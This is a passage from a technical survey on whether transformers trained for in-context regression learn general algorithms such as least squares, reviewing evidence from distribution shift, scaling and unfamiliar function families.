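This is the ridge formula with $\lambda=\sigma^2/\tau^2$, which approaches OLS as the noise goes to zero. With fewer examples than dimensions, many weight vectors fit noiseless data perfectly, and the formula gives the shortest one in that limit. Akyürek and colleagues found that their transformer did the same, and suggested that this was because the weight vectors in its training tasks came from a normal distribution centered at zero.

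We should therefore expect a large, well-trained model to agree with OLS or ridge regression on matched tests, given the loss it was trained on. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz tested a network without attention, which processes each example separately, averages the results and combines the average with the query. On matched prompts, this network also learned in context, though less accurately than the transformers. So the architecture affects how close training gets to the optimum, but the optimum is the same for any flexible architecture.

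The agreement also doesn't show that the model learned a general algorithm. OLS works for weight vectors of any length, but prompts that rarely occur in training contribute little to the training loss. Two models can therefore have nearly the same training loss and matched test score but give completely different answers to prompts that training almost never produces. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz point out that performance outside the range of the training prompts depends on the architecture, the optimizer and the loss.

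In 20 dimensions, training practically never produces a weight vector three times the usual length, so the model gets no feedback on how to handle one. Such a vector is still technically within the training distribution, because a normal distribution has no outer limit.

### A one-dimensional example

The effect of the training distribution is easiest to see with a single weight. Let $y=wx+\varepsilon$, where the noise $\varepsilon$ is normal with variance 1. The prompt contains one example, $x=1$ and $y=10$, and the query is $x=1$ again.

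OLS looks only at the example. It estimates $w$ as $\sum xy/\sum x^2=10$ and predicts 10.

Now take an ideal model trained on weights from the standard normal distribution $N(0,1)$. The formula above becomes

$$\hat w=\frac{\sum xy}{\sum x^2+1}=\frac{10}{2}=5$$

The training distribution suggests a weight near 0, and the example suggests 10. Both sources have variance 1, so they count equally and the prediction is halfway between them, at 5. If the prompt repeats the example $n$ times, the prediction is $10n/(n+1)$, which approaches 10 as $n$ grows.

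Finally, take an ideal model trained on only two tasks, $w=1$ and $w=-1$, each half of the time. The examples can only change the odds between these two:

$$\frac{P(w=1\mid\text{examples})}{P(w=-1\mid\text{examples})}=\frac{\exp\big(-\tfrac12\sum(y-x)^2\big)}{\exp\big(-\tfrac12\sum(y+x)^2\big)}=\exp\Big(2\sum xy\Big)$$

The posterior mean of $w$ is the probability of 1 minus the probability of −1. With $s=\sum xy$, this is

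$$\hat w=\frac{e^{s}-e^{-s}}{e^{s}+e^{-s}}=\tanh(s)$$

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1. After one example the prediction is $\tanh(10)$, about four billionths less than 1. More examples with an output of 10 only raise the probability the model assigns to a weight of 1.

| Copies of the example (1, 10) | OLS | Ideal model trained on $N(0,1)$ | Ideal model trained on ±1 |
|---|---|---|---|
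| 1 | 10 | 5 | just under 1 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | just under 1 |
| 9 | 10 | 9 | just under 1 |
| 99 | 10 | 9.9 | just under 1 |

Both formulas are standard in the theory of noisy communication. *Mutual Information and Minimum Mean-square Error in Gaussian Channels* (Guo, Shamai and Verdú) gives them as the best estimates of a signal received with normally distributed noise. The best estimate is half the received value if the signal is normally distributed and as strong as the noise, and the tanh of the received value if the signal is either 1 or −1.

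Matched tests would not reveal that the model trained on weights of ±1 can never learn a weight of 10. Suppose the test tasks also have weights of 1 or −1, and the prompt contains ten examples with $x=1$. The expected squared error in estimating $w$ is then 0.1 for OLS and about 0.002 for the ideal model, so by this measure the model looks roughly forty times better than OLS.

For the model trained on $N(0,1)$, matched tests hide the difference in another way. With $n$ examples at $x=1$, the expected squared error is $1/n$ for OLS and $1/(n+1)$ for the ideal model. After 20 examples, these errors are 0.050 and 0.048. An experimenter who sees two nearly identical curves could easily report that the model has learned OLS.

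The ±1 case assumes a model flexible enough to compute a tanh. Ahuja and Lopez-Paz also considered models whose predictions must be linear in the query and in the example outputs. For weights with mean zero, the best such model uses the ridge formula whatever the shape of the training distribution, because only the variance of the weights matters. Weights of 1 and −1 have the same mean and variance as standard normal weights. The best restricted model trained on them would therefore predict 5 after the example (1, 10), although no training task had a weight near 5.

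In that case the restriction itself makes the model more general, as it does for von Oswald's single layer of linear attention, starting from $W_0=0$. Ahn and colleagues proved that the best weights for a linear attention layer implement a form of gradient descent, so even the close match between von Oswald's trained and hand-built weights largely follows from the loss and the choice of layer. Ordinary transformers, with softmax attention and several layers, don't have this restriction.

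### How closely trained transformers follow the ideal

The table shows what ideal predictors would output, and a trained transformer can depart from this. The example prompt is also very unlikely. With weights from $N(0,1)$, the output at $x=1$ has a variance of 2, so the chance of an output as extreme as 10 is less than one in 600 billion. A real model would almost certainly never have trained on anything like it, and might predict 5, 3 or another value.

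Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2024), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, tested how closely transformers follow the Bayes predictor across many training distributions. In a many-dimensional version of the ±1 case, they trained a transformer on noiseless data with 20-dimensional weight vectors whose entries were all 1 or −1. It found the weights from fewer than 20 examples, which OLS cannot do. After about ten examples, the weights implied by its predictions started to cluster at 1 and −1. In an 8-dimensional version, the transformer's errors were close to those of a numerical approximation of the Bayes predictor.

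They also trained a transformer on weight vectors whose entries were 1, −1, 2 or −2 and whose second half repeated the first. This model did better than the one trained on ±1 vectors when each was tested on its own training distribution, but worse on normally distributed weight vectors. Scores on the training distribution were therefore a poor guide to which model had learned the more general method.

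In another experiment, Panwar and colleagues tested whether transformers prefer simple functions when only a few examples are available. The functions were sums of sine and cosine waves, with lower frequencies counting as simpler. A transformer trained on functions containing all ten frequencies showed no preference. When most training functions contained low frequencies and few contained high ones, the model favored low frequencies. Training biased toward high frequencies reversed the preference. If they had run only the version biased toward low frequencies, they might have reported that in-context learning favors simplicity, mistaking a property of the training data for a property of transformers.

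The transformer did not always match the Bayes predictor. On functions built from random cosine waves of a 10-dimensional input, it did much worse and barely improved after about 15 examples. On functions built from small square steps, the standard model had an error of 0.18 after 32 examples, while a larger model matched the Bayes predictor at 0.07. A match is therefore not automatic, because it requires enough capacity and successful training.

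Departures from the Bayes predictor can also help a model. Raventós and colleagues found that transformers trained on a long enough finite list of tasks do better on new tasks than the Bayes predictor for that list. The statistical argument therefore shows only that matched tests can't determine whether trained transformers fail outside their training distribution.

### Separate names for the two abilities

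Panwar and colleagues call the matched setup meta-ICL (MICL). They contrast it with language modeling, where models train on documents, and write that in MICL "the training and test data look similar".

They also introduced a hierarchical version, HMICL, in which each training prompt comes from one of several function families, such as linear functions and decision trees. They argue that this is closer to a language model, which can do many kinds of task depending on the prompt, but admit that concrete evidence of such a hierarchy in real training text is hard to find. In HMICL, the training and test tasks also still match whenever the test prompts come from the same mixture of families as the training prompts.

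For two families, the Bayes predictor is a weighted average

$$M(C)=\beta_1M_1(C)+\beta_2M_2(C)$$

where $M_1$ and $M_2$ are the Bayes predictors for each family alone, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ are the probabilities of the families given the prompt. As examples accumulate, one of these probabilities approaches 1. The model then appears to recognize the family and switch to the right algorithm, but Panwar and colleagues point out that no separate step of recognition is needed. They tested this on a mixture of two kinds of weight vector, and the transformer's errors almost exactly matched those of the formula. What looks like a sophisticated ability to choose algorithms can again follow from the loss.

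Breslow, Han and colleagues (2026), who include two of Shen's co-authors, draw the same line between meta-ICL and emergent ICL in *Convergent Emergence of In-Context Learning Across Modalities*. They go further than the original objection by calling meta-ICL task-specific, with little generalization beyond the family used in training, while they expect emergent ICL to generalize much better. But they add that recent work in robotics has had success with meta-ICL even outside the training distribution, which calls the division into question. How far a model's ability extends therefore has to be tested separately from how the model acquired it.

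*The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about regression alone. It reports evidence that transformers trained for in-context regression fail when the prompt distribution shifts, and treats this as a counterexample to the informal claim that good regression performance shows a model has learned a generalizable procedure. A shortcut that works only on the training distribution could perform just as well on test prompts drawn from that distribution.

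### Why researchers still use matched tasks

The best reply is that researchers need simple settings to analyze anything. With regression, Raventós and colleagues could set the number of training tasks and calculate the best possible predictor, which would be very hard to do for a language model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that in-context ridge regression is a nontrivial test, because the model has to compute a new estimate from each prompt instead of applying one fixed linear function. Shen and colleagues accept that turning to simpler settings is natural, but they ask researchers to keep these settings close enough to language models for conclusions to carry over.

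A second part of the reply is that natural text may not be so different from the synthetic data. A list of countries with their capitals is a series of input-output pairs, though nobody wrote it to train a model. *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning* (2024) acknowledges a "clear divergence" between natural text and prompts made of examples, but looks for the source of ICL in repeated patterns within the text. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, argue that ICL follows predictably from next-token training. If text contains enough implicit tasks, next-token prediction includes something like the ICL objective.

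Riechers and colleagues mainly study in-distribution ICL, and they conclude that a model's performance on any task depends on the whole collection of tasks in its pretraining. This supports applying the general principle that a model approaches the best predictor for its training data to models trained on ordinary text, but not the specific findings about OLS or gradient descent, which came from normally distributed weight vectors and squared error. In the one-dimensional example, changing the training weights alone replaced ridge regression with a tanh, and ordinary text differs from both training sets far more than they differ from each other.

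To support the reply, researchers would first have to find implicit tasks in real text and show that they cause ICL. Removing the passages that contain these tasks from the training data should weaken the ability more than removing the same amount of other text. Researchers would then have to show that the mechanism found in a regression model also appears in a model trained only on text, and that it predicts where that model fails as well as where it succeeds. For instance, gradient descent with a fixed step size makes specific errors when the inputs become larger, and an account based on recognizing familiar tasks gives no reason to expect those errors.

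Researchers can also add passages they suspect of producing the ability to a model's training data and see whether the ability appears. *From Copying to Composition* (2026) reports such an experiment on SmolLM2-1.7B, a small language model. Each version of the model trained on another billion tokens. In one version, synthetic documents replaced about 3% of the text. In others, the replacements were passages, taken from existing text, that define a term and use it later. The reply relies on implicit tasks of this sort.

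After training on the synthetic documents, the model gave exactly the right answer 99.4% of the time, and its measured probability of copying was 0.006. It had passed both of the experiment's thresholds by the first checkpoint, after about 50 million tokens. After training on the mined passages, the model was right only 1.3% of the time, and its copying probability stayed near 0.84, the same as with no replacements.

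This counts against the idea that any passage with the right general structure will teach the skill. However, the comparison was between whole sets of documents, so it doesn't show which property of the synthetic ones mattered. The mined passages also made up only about 30 million tokens, which is small compared with a language model's full pretraining data.

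## Does a model trained on linear regression carry out a general regression algorithm?

Matched tests can't distinguish ordinary least squares (OLS) from a rule that works only on the training distribution, but tests on altered prompts can. OLS is a convenient benchmark because its response to rescaling is known exactly. Take enough noiseless examples to determine the weight vector $w$, and multiply every input by $c$. The rule stays the same, so the outputs also grow by a factor of $c$, and the OLS estimate becomes

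$$\big(c^2X^\top X\big)^{-1}(cX)^\top(cy)=\big(X^\top X\big)^{-1}X^\top y=w$$

The factors of $c^2$ cancel, so the estimate is still correct. If $w$ grows instead, the outputs and the estimate grow with it, and the error is again zero.

A failure on larger weights is stronger evidence against a general regression algorithm than a failure on larger inputs. OLS, ridge regression with a fixed penalty, and gradient descent that starts from zero and takes a fixed number of fixed-size steps are all linear in the outputs. If the outputs become ten times as large, so do the predictions. A model whose predictions don't grow in proportion is therefore not running any of these methods. Gradient descent with a fixed step size can itself fail on larger inputs, so a model that fails on them could still be running it.

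### One layer of linear attention

For a very simple model, mathematicians can work out exactly what training produces. In *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*, Zhang and colleagues analyzed a single layer of linear attention. Its training prompts contain $N$ noiseless examples. The weight vectors come from a standard normal distribution, and the inputs from a normal distribution with covariance matrix $\Lambda$, which records how much the inputs vary in each direction. They proved that gradient flow, an idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps, reaches the lowest possible training loss from a suitable starting point. On a test prompt with $M$ examples, the trained layer then predicts

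$$\hat y=x_{\text{query}}^\top\,\Gamma^{-1}\Big(\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M y_ix_i\Big),\qquad \Gamma=\Big(1+\frac1N\Big)\Lambda+\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)}{N}I$$

Here $\operatorname{tr}(\Lambda)$ is the sum of the variances of the input's entries. When the training prompts are long, $\Gamma$ is close to $\Lambda$. The OLS prediction has nearly the same form:

$$\hat y_{\text{OLS}}=x_{\text{query}}^\top\Big(\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M x_ix_i^\top\Big)^{-1}\Big(\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M y_ix_i\Big)$$

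The trained layer differs from OLS in which matrix is inverted. OLS computes this matrix from the examples in the prompt, while the trained layer always uses the matrix $\Gamma$ that it learned in training.

This explains which changes the layer tolerates. With $y_i=w^\top x_i$, the average of $y_ix_i$ is the average of $x_ix_i^\top$ times $w$, which is close to $\Lambda w$ when there are many examples. Multiplying by $\Gamma^{-1}$ roughly cancels $\Lambda$, so the prediction is close to $x_{\text{query}}^\top w$, the correct answer. This holds for any $w$, so the layer tolerates a shift in the task. Noise in the outputs averages out, and if the true rule isn't linear, the prediction approaches that of the best linear rule. The query appears only as a factor at the front, so it can also come from a different distribution, as long as it doesn't depend on the examples.

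Covariate shift breaks the cancellation. If the inputs are $c$ times as large, the average of $x_ix_i^\top$ approaches $c^2\Lambda$, but $\Gamma$ doesn't change:

$$\hat y\approx x_{\text{query}}^\top\Lambda^{-1}(c^2\Lambda)w=c^2\,x_{\text{query}}^\top w$$

Tripling the inputs makes the prediction nine times too large, just as a slope of 3 became 27 in the earlier example of von Oswald's construction. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the layer's algorithm isn't OLS, even where the predictions look similar.

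The layer is also a poor regression method when the test prompts match the training prompts. With 20 dimensions, standard normal inputs and 40 examples in each training and test prompt, their error formula gives 0.34, on a scale where always predicting zero gives 1. The 12-layer transformer of Garg and colleagues reached 0.0006. Even with unlimited test examples, the layer's error would only fall to 0.12, because $\Gamma$ depends on the length of the training prompts.

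Varying the input distribution during training did not solve the problem in a case that Zhang and colleagues analyzed. Each prompt had its own input variances, drawn from an exponential distribution with mean 1. The layer again reached the lowest possible loss, but with long prompts its average prediction was a third of the correct value. The error occurs because the layer stores one matrix and can't compute a new one for each prompt. A mismatch can't be the cause, since the test prompts come from the training distribution.

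### Larger and shifted inputs in deeper transformers

Deeper transformers could in principle compute that matrix from the prompt. Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models on 20-dimensional regression, some with one fixed input distribution and others with new input variances for each prompt. The models trained on the fixed distribution still worked on moderately varied inputs, but failed when the variances were 4 or 9 times as large, which doubles or triples the typical input size. Models trained on varied distributions did better, but still did worse than OLS at the largest variance.

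The error also jumped when test prompts were longer than the training prompts, although extra examples never hurt OLS on noiseless data. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the cause is the position encodings, vectors that mark each place in the prompt. Training adjusts these vectors only for places that occur in the training prompts, so the rest keep their random starting values.

Ahuja and Lopez-Paz trained on 10-dimensional inputs centered at zero, then tested on inputs whose entries were all centered at 2, a mild shift, or at 4, a severe one. The test is fair because the shift doesn't change the correct prediction for a given prompt. But it also increases the typical length of the inputs from about 3 to about 7 or 13, so this is partly a test of scale.

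They compared transformers of 12 and 16 layers with the attention-free network described earlier, in versions with 4 to 26 layers. Under the mild shift, the transformers lost accuracy gradually, while the attention-free network became erratic. Under the severe shift, neither kind of model could learn from the examples. Both kinds of model have the same optimal predictor, so the transformers' advantage under the mild shift must come from their architecture or from how training proceeds. Accuracy on matched prompts didn't predict which models would do better on shifted ones.

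### Boundary values

According to Zhang's theorem, a single linear attention layer can handle a weight vector of any length. Naim, Fouilhé and Asher (2024), in *Re-examining learning linear functions in context*, found that ordinary transformers with softmax attention can't. They trained more than 30 small transformers on lines of the form $f(x)=ax+b$. For one 12-layer model, they drew the training values of $a$, $b$ and $x$ from a standard normal distribution, then tested it on lines with larger coefficients but kept the distribution of $x$ the same. When the coefficients had a standard deviation of 3, the squared error was 0.3, less than 2% of the error from always predicting zero. With a standard deviation of 10, it was 73.5, or 37%. Averaging the outputs of the three examples nearest to the query gave an error of 4.0 on that last test, so the prompts contained information that the model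 failed to use.

When the models failed, their predictions rose with the correct output up to a limit and then stayed flat. Naim and colleagues call these limits boundary values. If $a$, $b$ and $x$ all lie between −5 and 5, the largest possible output in training is $5\times5+5=30$. When a model trained this way was tested on the line $f(x)=9x$, its predictions rose to about 30 and then levelled off. Much farther out, they became erratic but stayed within the limits. The researchers suspect that the models memorize the largest and smallest outputs they train on.

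They also described a trade-off in which training on a wider range raises the limits but reduces precision. Naim, Bolte and Asher (2025) measured it in *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning*. The table shows the squared error on lines whose coefficients lie between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$, with test inputs between −1 and 1. OLS would have zero error throughout.

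| Range of $a$, $b$ and $x$ in training | Error at $\sigma=1$ | Error at $\sigma=5$ | Error at $\sigma=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.000009 | 4.29 | 27.06 |
| −5 to 5 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 1.61 |
| −10 to 10 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| −100 to 100 | 2,218 | 2,472 | 2,093 |

The training loss probably explains much of this trade-off. Squared error penalizes a miss of 1 equally whether the correct output is 2 or 10,000, and the widest training range produces outputs of up to 10,100. Each model's error at $\sigma=1$ is between 0.002% and 0.02% of the average squared output in its own training data, so relative precision varies far less than the errors in the table do. Naim and colleagues also don't blame the architecture for the last row, because the outputs in that training range are so much larger.

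### Distribution-independent in-context learning

Naim and colleagues distinguish two definitions of success. *In-distribution ICL* is success on matched prompts that contain enough examples to determine the function. *Distribution-independent ICL* requires the error to stay below a fixed tolerance for every function in the class, every query and every set of examples that determines the function. OLS meets the second definition for linear functions, but their transformers met only the first. The second definition is so strict, however, that even a computer running OLS would fail it once the numbers were large enough, because computers round numbers and the tolerance is fixed.

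They also tried a harder, nonlinear problem with 10-dimensional inputs. For each prompt, they generated a random neural network with 100 hidden units and used it to compute the outputs. After training a transformer on such prompts, they tested it with larger outputs (a target-scale shift) and with a wider range of inputs (a feature-support shift). On a scale where always predicting zero gives 1, the errors were:

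| Test prompts | Error |
|---|---|
| Same distribution as in training | 0.229 |
| Outputs 10 times as large | 0.792 |
| Inputs 3 times as wide | 0.768 |

The random networks have no constant terms, so tripling an input triples the output. The prompts with wider inputs are therefore scaled-up copies of ordinary prompts, and a method that first scaled them down to the usual size would lose no accuracy. The transformer evidently didn't do this. However, its error was 0.229 even on prompts that matched its training, so it hadn't learned this problem nearly as well as it had learned linear functions.

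Naim and colleagues propose two architectural causes. One is the final normalization step, which rescales a standard transformer's last internal vector to a limited size before the model turns it into a prediction. They proved that this bounds the prediction, whatever the prompt contains. But a model they trained without this step still failed, with an error of 36.0 on lines at $\sigma=10$, compared with 27.1 for the standard model. They infer that the standard model isn't just capping the output of a correct internal rule.

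The other proposed cause is that attention becomes too concentrated. As the query moved outside its training range, the first layer gave most of its attention to very few positions in the prompt, on average the equivalent of fewer than two at $\sigma=9$. The evidence for this cause is weaker, because making attention more even didn't help, either in a finished model or throughout training, and models with linear attention also failed. The concentration may just be another effect of unfamiliar input.

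### Inputs in new directions

Larger inputs and weights produce numbers that rarely or never appeared in training. Hill, Eyre and Creager (2025), in *Transformers Don’t In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, changed the direction of the inputs instead. They trained a transformer on 20-dimensional regression with all inputs in a random 10-dimensional subspace, then tested it on inputs from the orthogonal 10-dimensional subspace. The test inputs and outputs were about as large as those in training.

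OLS did equally well on both kinds of input, but the transformer's error rose sharply on the unfamiliar kind. When Hill and colleagues blended them, the error grew steadily with the share of the unfamiliar part. The error also differed from that of OLS applied to the familiar part alone, so the transformer wasn't just ignoring the unfamiliar part. Restricting the weight vectors instead of the inputs gave very similar results. Garg's transformer had passed the reverse test, in which the training inputs covered all directions and the test inputs covered only half of them.

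Hill and colleagues also claim that transformers don't carry out OLS even on matched prompts, because the error of OLS is several orders of magnitude lower once there are enough examples. This claim is less persuasive, because OLS is exact on noiseless data apart from rounding, so any approximation looks poor by comparison. The error of their ridge regression baseline was also several orders of magnitude higher than that of OLS, even though ridge regression is a general regression algorithm.

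They also looked for signs of the training distribution inside the model. For each prompt, they collected the transformer's final internal vectors and found the directions in which these varied most. On prompts like those in training, the top two directions were almost the same every time, a pattern they call a spectral signature. They then defined a region that should contain about 95% of such prompts. It contained 94% of new prompts from the training subspace and 19% of prompts from the unfamiliar subspace. For a model trained on all 20 dimensions, the figures were 91% and 93%, so the signature reflects the training data, not something special about either subspace.

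Prompts that fit the signature more closely had lower errors. But this comparison pooled familiar and unfamiliar prompts, which differ in both fit and error, so the correlation may not hold within either group. The signature could help detect unfamiliar prompts, but it doesn't show which computation goes wrong.

### Does an algorithm with a limited range still count?

A transformer might carry out OLS but only over a limited range, much as an eight-digit pocket calculator can add but fails on nine-digit numbers. *Transformers as Statisticians* (2023) supports this possibility by proving that transformers can approximate ridge regression to any desired precision.

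Some of Naim's own results fit this reading quite well. The model that followed $f(x)=9x$ up to an output of 30 had trained only on slopes between −5 and 5, so it handled a slope it had never met as long as the output was in range. The sharp rise in error also looks less damning if we compare it with that of an imaginary program that carries out OLS perfectly and then cuts off every prediction at ±2. This is the largest output possible when $a$, $b$ and $x$ lie between −1 and 1. The program's expected squared error would be

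$$\frac{1}{3\sigma}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\max(0,\;\sigma-2+ax)^3\Big]$$

where $a$ is uniform between $-\sigma$ and $\sigma$, and $x$ between −1 and 1.

| $\sigma$ | Measured error of the transformer | Expected error of OLS cut off at ±2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000009 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 4.29 | 3.47 |
| 10 | 27.06 | 25.96 |

A perfect algorithm with a cutoff would thus produce most of the transformer's error, but this doesn't prove that the transformer contains one. At $\sigma=10$, about four fifths of the correct outputs lie beyond ±2, so the average error mostly reflects the cutoff and shows little about how the model handles steep lines when the output is small.

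Hill's results are much harder to explain this way, because the numbers in the test prompts were no larger than usual. If a defender counts the unfamiliar directions as outside the model's range too, then "range" means little more than the training distribution, and the claim that the model runs OLS within its range adds nothing to the finding that it does well on matched prompts. Evidence that transformers use a second-order method has a similar limit, since *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* used the same distribution for training and testing.

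Misleading prompts allow a more detailed comparison than average error does. If a transformer runs OLS, a prompt altered to fool one should fool the other in the same way. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) reports that the two agreed less as the false prediction moved farther from the training distribution. They disagreed considerably more on prompts designed to fool the transformer than on those designed to fool OLS.

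A better experiment would keep every number in the prompt within its training range but use a task from far outside the training distribution. For a model trained on $a$, $b$ and $x$ between −1 and 1, researchers could use $f(x)=10x$ with inputs between −0.1 and 0.1. The outputs would stay between −1 and 1, so a cutoff at ±2 would not affect them. OLS with that cutoff should find the slope of 10, perhaps with slightly larger errors than usual because the steep slope magnifies small inaccuracies in the inputs. A rule fitted to the training distribution might never use a slope above 1, in which case its mean squared error would be at least 0.27, not much better than the 0.33 from always predicting zero.

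The experiment would also need a model known to run an algorithm, to check that the test can detect one. In *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to reproduce individual steps of gradient descent, applied it repeatedly, and compared it with a transformer trained on regression problems in the usual way. When they made the regression weights ten times as large, the transformer's squared error grew by a factor of about $10^8$. On these problems, the error of the model trained on single steps was about 10,000 times lower than the transformer's. Real gradient descent kept roughly the same precision throughout.

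The jump of $10^8$ doesn't by itself rule out an algorithm with a limited range, since a cutoff could produce it if the original error was tiny. The comparison also changed both the training and the architecture. The model trained on single steps used convolutions and explicit multiplication instead of softmax attention, because Liu and colleagues had proved that one layer of softmax attention can't multiply numbers exactly. To find out which change made the difference, researchers would have to train the same architecture both ways.

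## Can a model learn in context a kind of function it was never trained on?

So far the test functions have been linear, like the training functions. A harder test gives the model examples from a family of functions it was not trained on. Yadlowsky and colleagues trained transformers on one or two families and tested them on functions inside and outside those families.

### Choosing among trained families

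Their main transformer was the same size as Garg's, with 9.5 million parameters, and trained on about a billion prompts. They used four families of functions. The dense linear functions have 20 nonzero weights, and the sparse ones have 2. The ReLU networks have a hidden layer of 100 units, each of which outputs a weighted sum of the inputs, or zero if that sum is negative. The sinusoids have the form $b\cos(2\pi\omega x)$, where the input $x$ is a single number and the height $b$ and frequency $\omega$ are random.

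When they trained a model on two families of functions, they picked one at random for each prompt. A model trained on an even mixture of dense and sparse functions did about as well on each family as a model trained on that family alone. They compared the models after 16 examples, when knowing the family helps, because 16 noiseless examples can determine the 2 nonzero weights of a sparse function but not the 20 of a dense one. The model evidently identified the family from the examples, and its initial uncertainty barely hurt its predictions. Results were similar for uneven mixtures and for mixtures of dense functions and ReLU networks. Smaller models, with 0.2 or 1.2 million parameters, did clearly worse on sparse functions. As with Panwar's mixtures, selecting the right family directly lowers the training loss.

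Models trained on only one of the two linear families did poorly on the other. Yadlowsky and colleagues count both results as failures to generalize, but the dense-trained model's result may not be one. After 16 examples, OLS has an expected error of 0.2 on either family, on a scale where always predicting zero gives 1. A dense-trained model with that error on sparse functions could be running a general algorithm that doesn't use the fact that most weights are zero, and it would catch up after 20 examples. The sparse-trained model's result is stronger evidence of a failure to generalize, because a dense function contradicts the assumption that only two weights matter.

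On functions with about 4 nonzero weights, the mixture-trained model's predictions differed from those of both single-family models and seemed to lie between them. The model may therefore have been able to combine the families it was trained on. Yadlowsky and colleagues tested this idea on lines and sinusoids, which are easier to tell apart.

### Sums of familiar functions

A mixture of families in training is very different from a sum of functions at test, although both can have weights of one half:

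$$\text{Mixture:}\quad f(x)=\begin{cases}ax & \text{with probability } \tfrac12\\ b\cos(2\pi\omega x) & \text{with probability } \tfrac12\end{cases}$$

$$\text{Sum:}\quad f(x)=\tfrac12\,ax+\tfrac12\,b\cos(2\pi\omega x)$$

In the training mixture, all the points in a prompt lie on one line or on one wave. The sum of a line and a wave is a tilted wave, which no training prompt contains, however the mixture is weighted.

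Yadlowsky and colleagues found that the model trained on the mixture predicted lines and waves well but couldn't fit their sum. Its predictions were reasonable when one part dominated the sum, but became erratic and bore little relation to the examples when both parts contributed substantially. A model trained only on lines at least came close to the line of best fit.

A few noiseless points on a tilted wave rule out every line and every wave of a plausible frequency. Both families then have essentially zero probability, so the Bayes predictor doesn't determine a correct answer, and the training loss doesn't favor one answer over another.

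They also tested sinusoids with unusual frequencies. The training frequencies averaged 1, and at most about 100 of the billion training prompts had a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The model predicted adequately at moderately rare frequencies but failed at extremely rare ones. Fast waves are also harder to fit from a few points, so unfamiliarity may not fully explain the failure at high frequencies.

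Yadlowsky and colleagues concluded that in-context learning depends more on what the training data cover than on a general ability to learn new functions. They also tried to train a model that received numbers as tokens, as a language model does, but its loss barely fell. They therefore left open whether the results apply to language models.

In *Understanding the Generalization of In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Zhang and colleagues asked whether a model trained on one kind of sum can handle others. They trained one model on five single waves, and another on four single waves and weighted sums of $\sin x$ and $\sin 2x$. The table shows the average squared error after 31 to 40 examples.

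| Test function (weighted sum) | Trained on single waves only | Also trained on sums of $\sin x$ and $\sin 2x$ | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ | 0.0017 | 0.0027 | 0.093 |
| $\sin x$ and $\cos 2x$ | 0.061 | 0.0002 | 0.095 |
| $\cos x$ and $\sin 2x$ | 0.047 | 0.0053 | 0.101 |
| All four waves | 0.184 | 0.0007 | 0.359 |

Training on just one kind of sum made the others much easier for the model, including sums of four waves. The top row is an exception, probably because a sum of $\sin x$ and $\cos x$ is another wave of the same frequency, shifted sideways. When Zhang and colleagues finetuned LLaMA-3, a pretrained language model, on function fitting, it also struggled with combinations unless the finetuning data included some. Its pretraining on text apparently hadn't taught it to add functions in context.

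### Fitting the wrong family

To look more closely at how a model handles an unfamiliar family of functions, Wang and colleagues trained three transformers on 20-dimensional inputs: one on linear functions, one on quadratic functions (weighted sums of the squared inputs) and one on two-layer ReLU networks. They tested each transformer on all three families. For comparison, they used gradient descent to fit a function from that transformer's training family to the prompt's examples. The comparison for the transformer trained on linear functions was therefore a linear function, even when the data were quadratic.

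Given enough examples, each transformer's error on an unfamiliar family of functions approached that of its comparison model. Wang and colleagues concluded that the transformer searches for the best solution within its training family.

This match alone is weak evidence on quadratic functions. The inputs are symmetric around zero, so they are uncorrelated with their squares, and the best linear function has all its weights equal to zero. A transformer that always outputs zero would match it too. The test on ReLU networks is more informative because each hidden unit computes $\max(0,z)=\tfrac12 z+\tfrac12|z|$, and a linear function can capture the first term, which removes half of the squared error on average.

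Stronger evidence comes from a peak in the error at exactly 20 examples, which a transformer that always answered zero would not have. With fewer than 20, OLS can choose the shortest of the weight vectors that fit. With exactly 20, only one vector fits every point, and it often has to be very long because the data aren't linear. With more than 20, no vector fits every point, and the misfits start to average out. This pattern is called double descent, and Garg's model showed it on noisy data.

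Neural networks can also show double descent, so Wang and colleagues go too far in calling it unique to linear regression. But a linear fit does predict a peak in error when the number of examples equals the number of weights. The quadratic-trained transformer also had a peak at 20 examples, as we would expect from a model that fits one weight to each of the 20 squared inputs.

Transformers trained on linear functions did no better on quadratic functions or ReLU networks when the number of different weight vectors in training was increased, even to a million.

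### Which trained family the model prefers

They also trained a transformer on all three families and tested it on four others, including cubic functions and sums of a linear and a quadratic function. On all four, it did about as well as the transformer trained only on ReLU networks, which was always the best of the three single-family transformers. This held even for the linear-plus-quadratic sums, although its training had included linear and quadratic functions separately.

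Wang and colleagues call this the low-test-error preference, meaning that the model favors whichever trained function fits the prompt best. They analyzed it for an ideal model trained on linear tasks whose weight vectors form several clusters. Let cluster $m$ have center $w_m$ and make up a share $\pi_m$ of the training tasks. After $T$ examples, the ideal model gives it a new share $\tilde\pi_m$. The odds between two clusters are then

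$$\frac{\tilde\pi_\alpha}{\tilde\pi_\beta}=\frac{\pi_\alpha}{\pi_\beta}\exp(\Psi_\mu+\Psi_w)$$

Here $\Psi_\mu$ favors the cluster whose training inputs were more like those in the prompt, and $\Psi_w$ depends on how well each cluster fits the outputs. They prove that $\Psi_w$ is never negative if $w_\alpha$ has a lower squared error on the examples than $w_\beta$.

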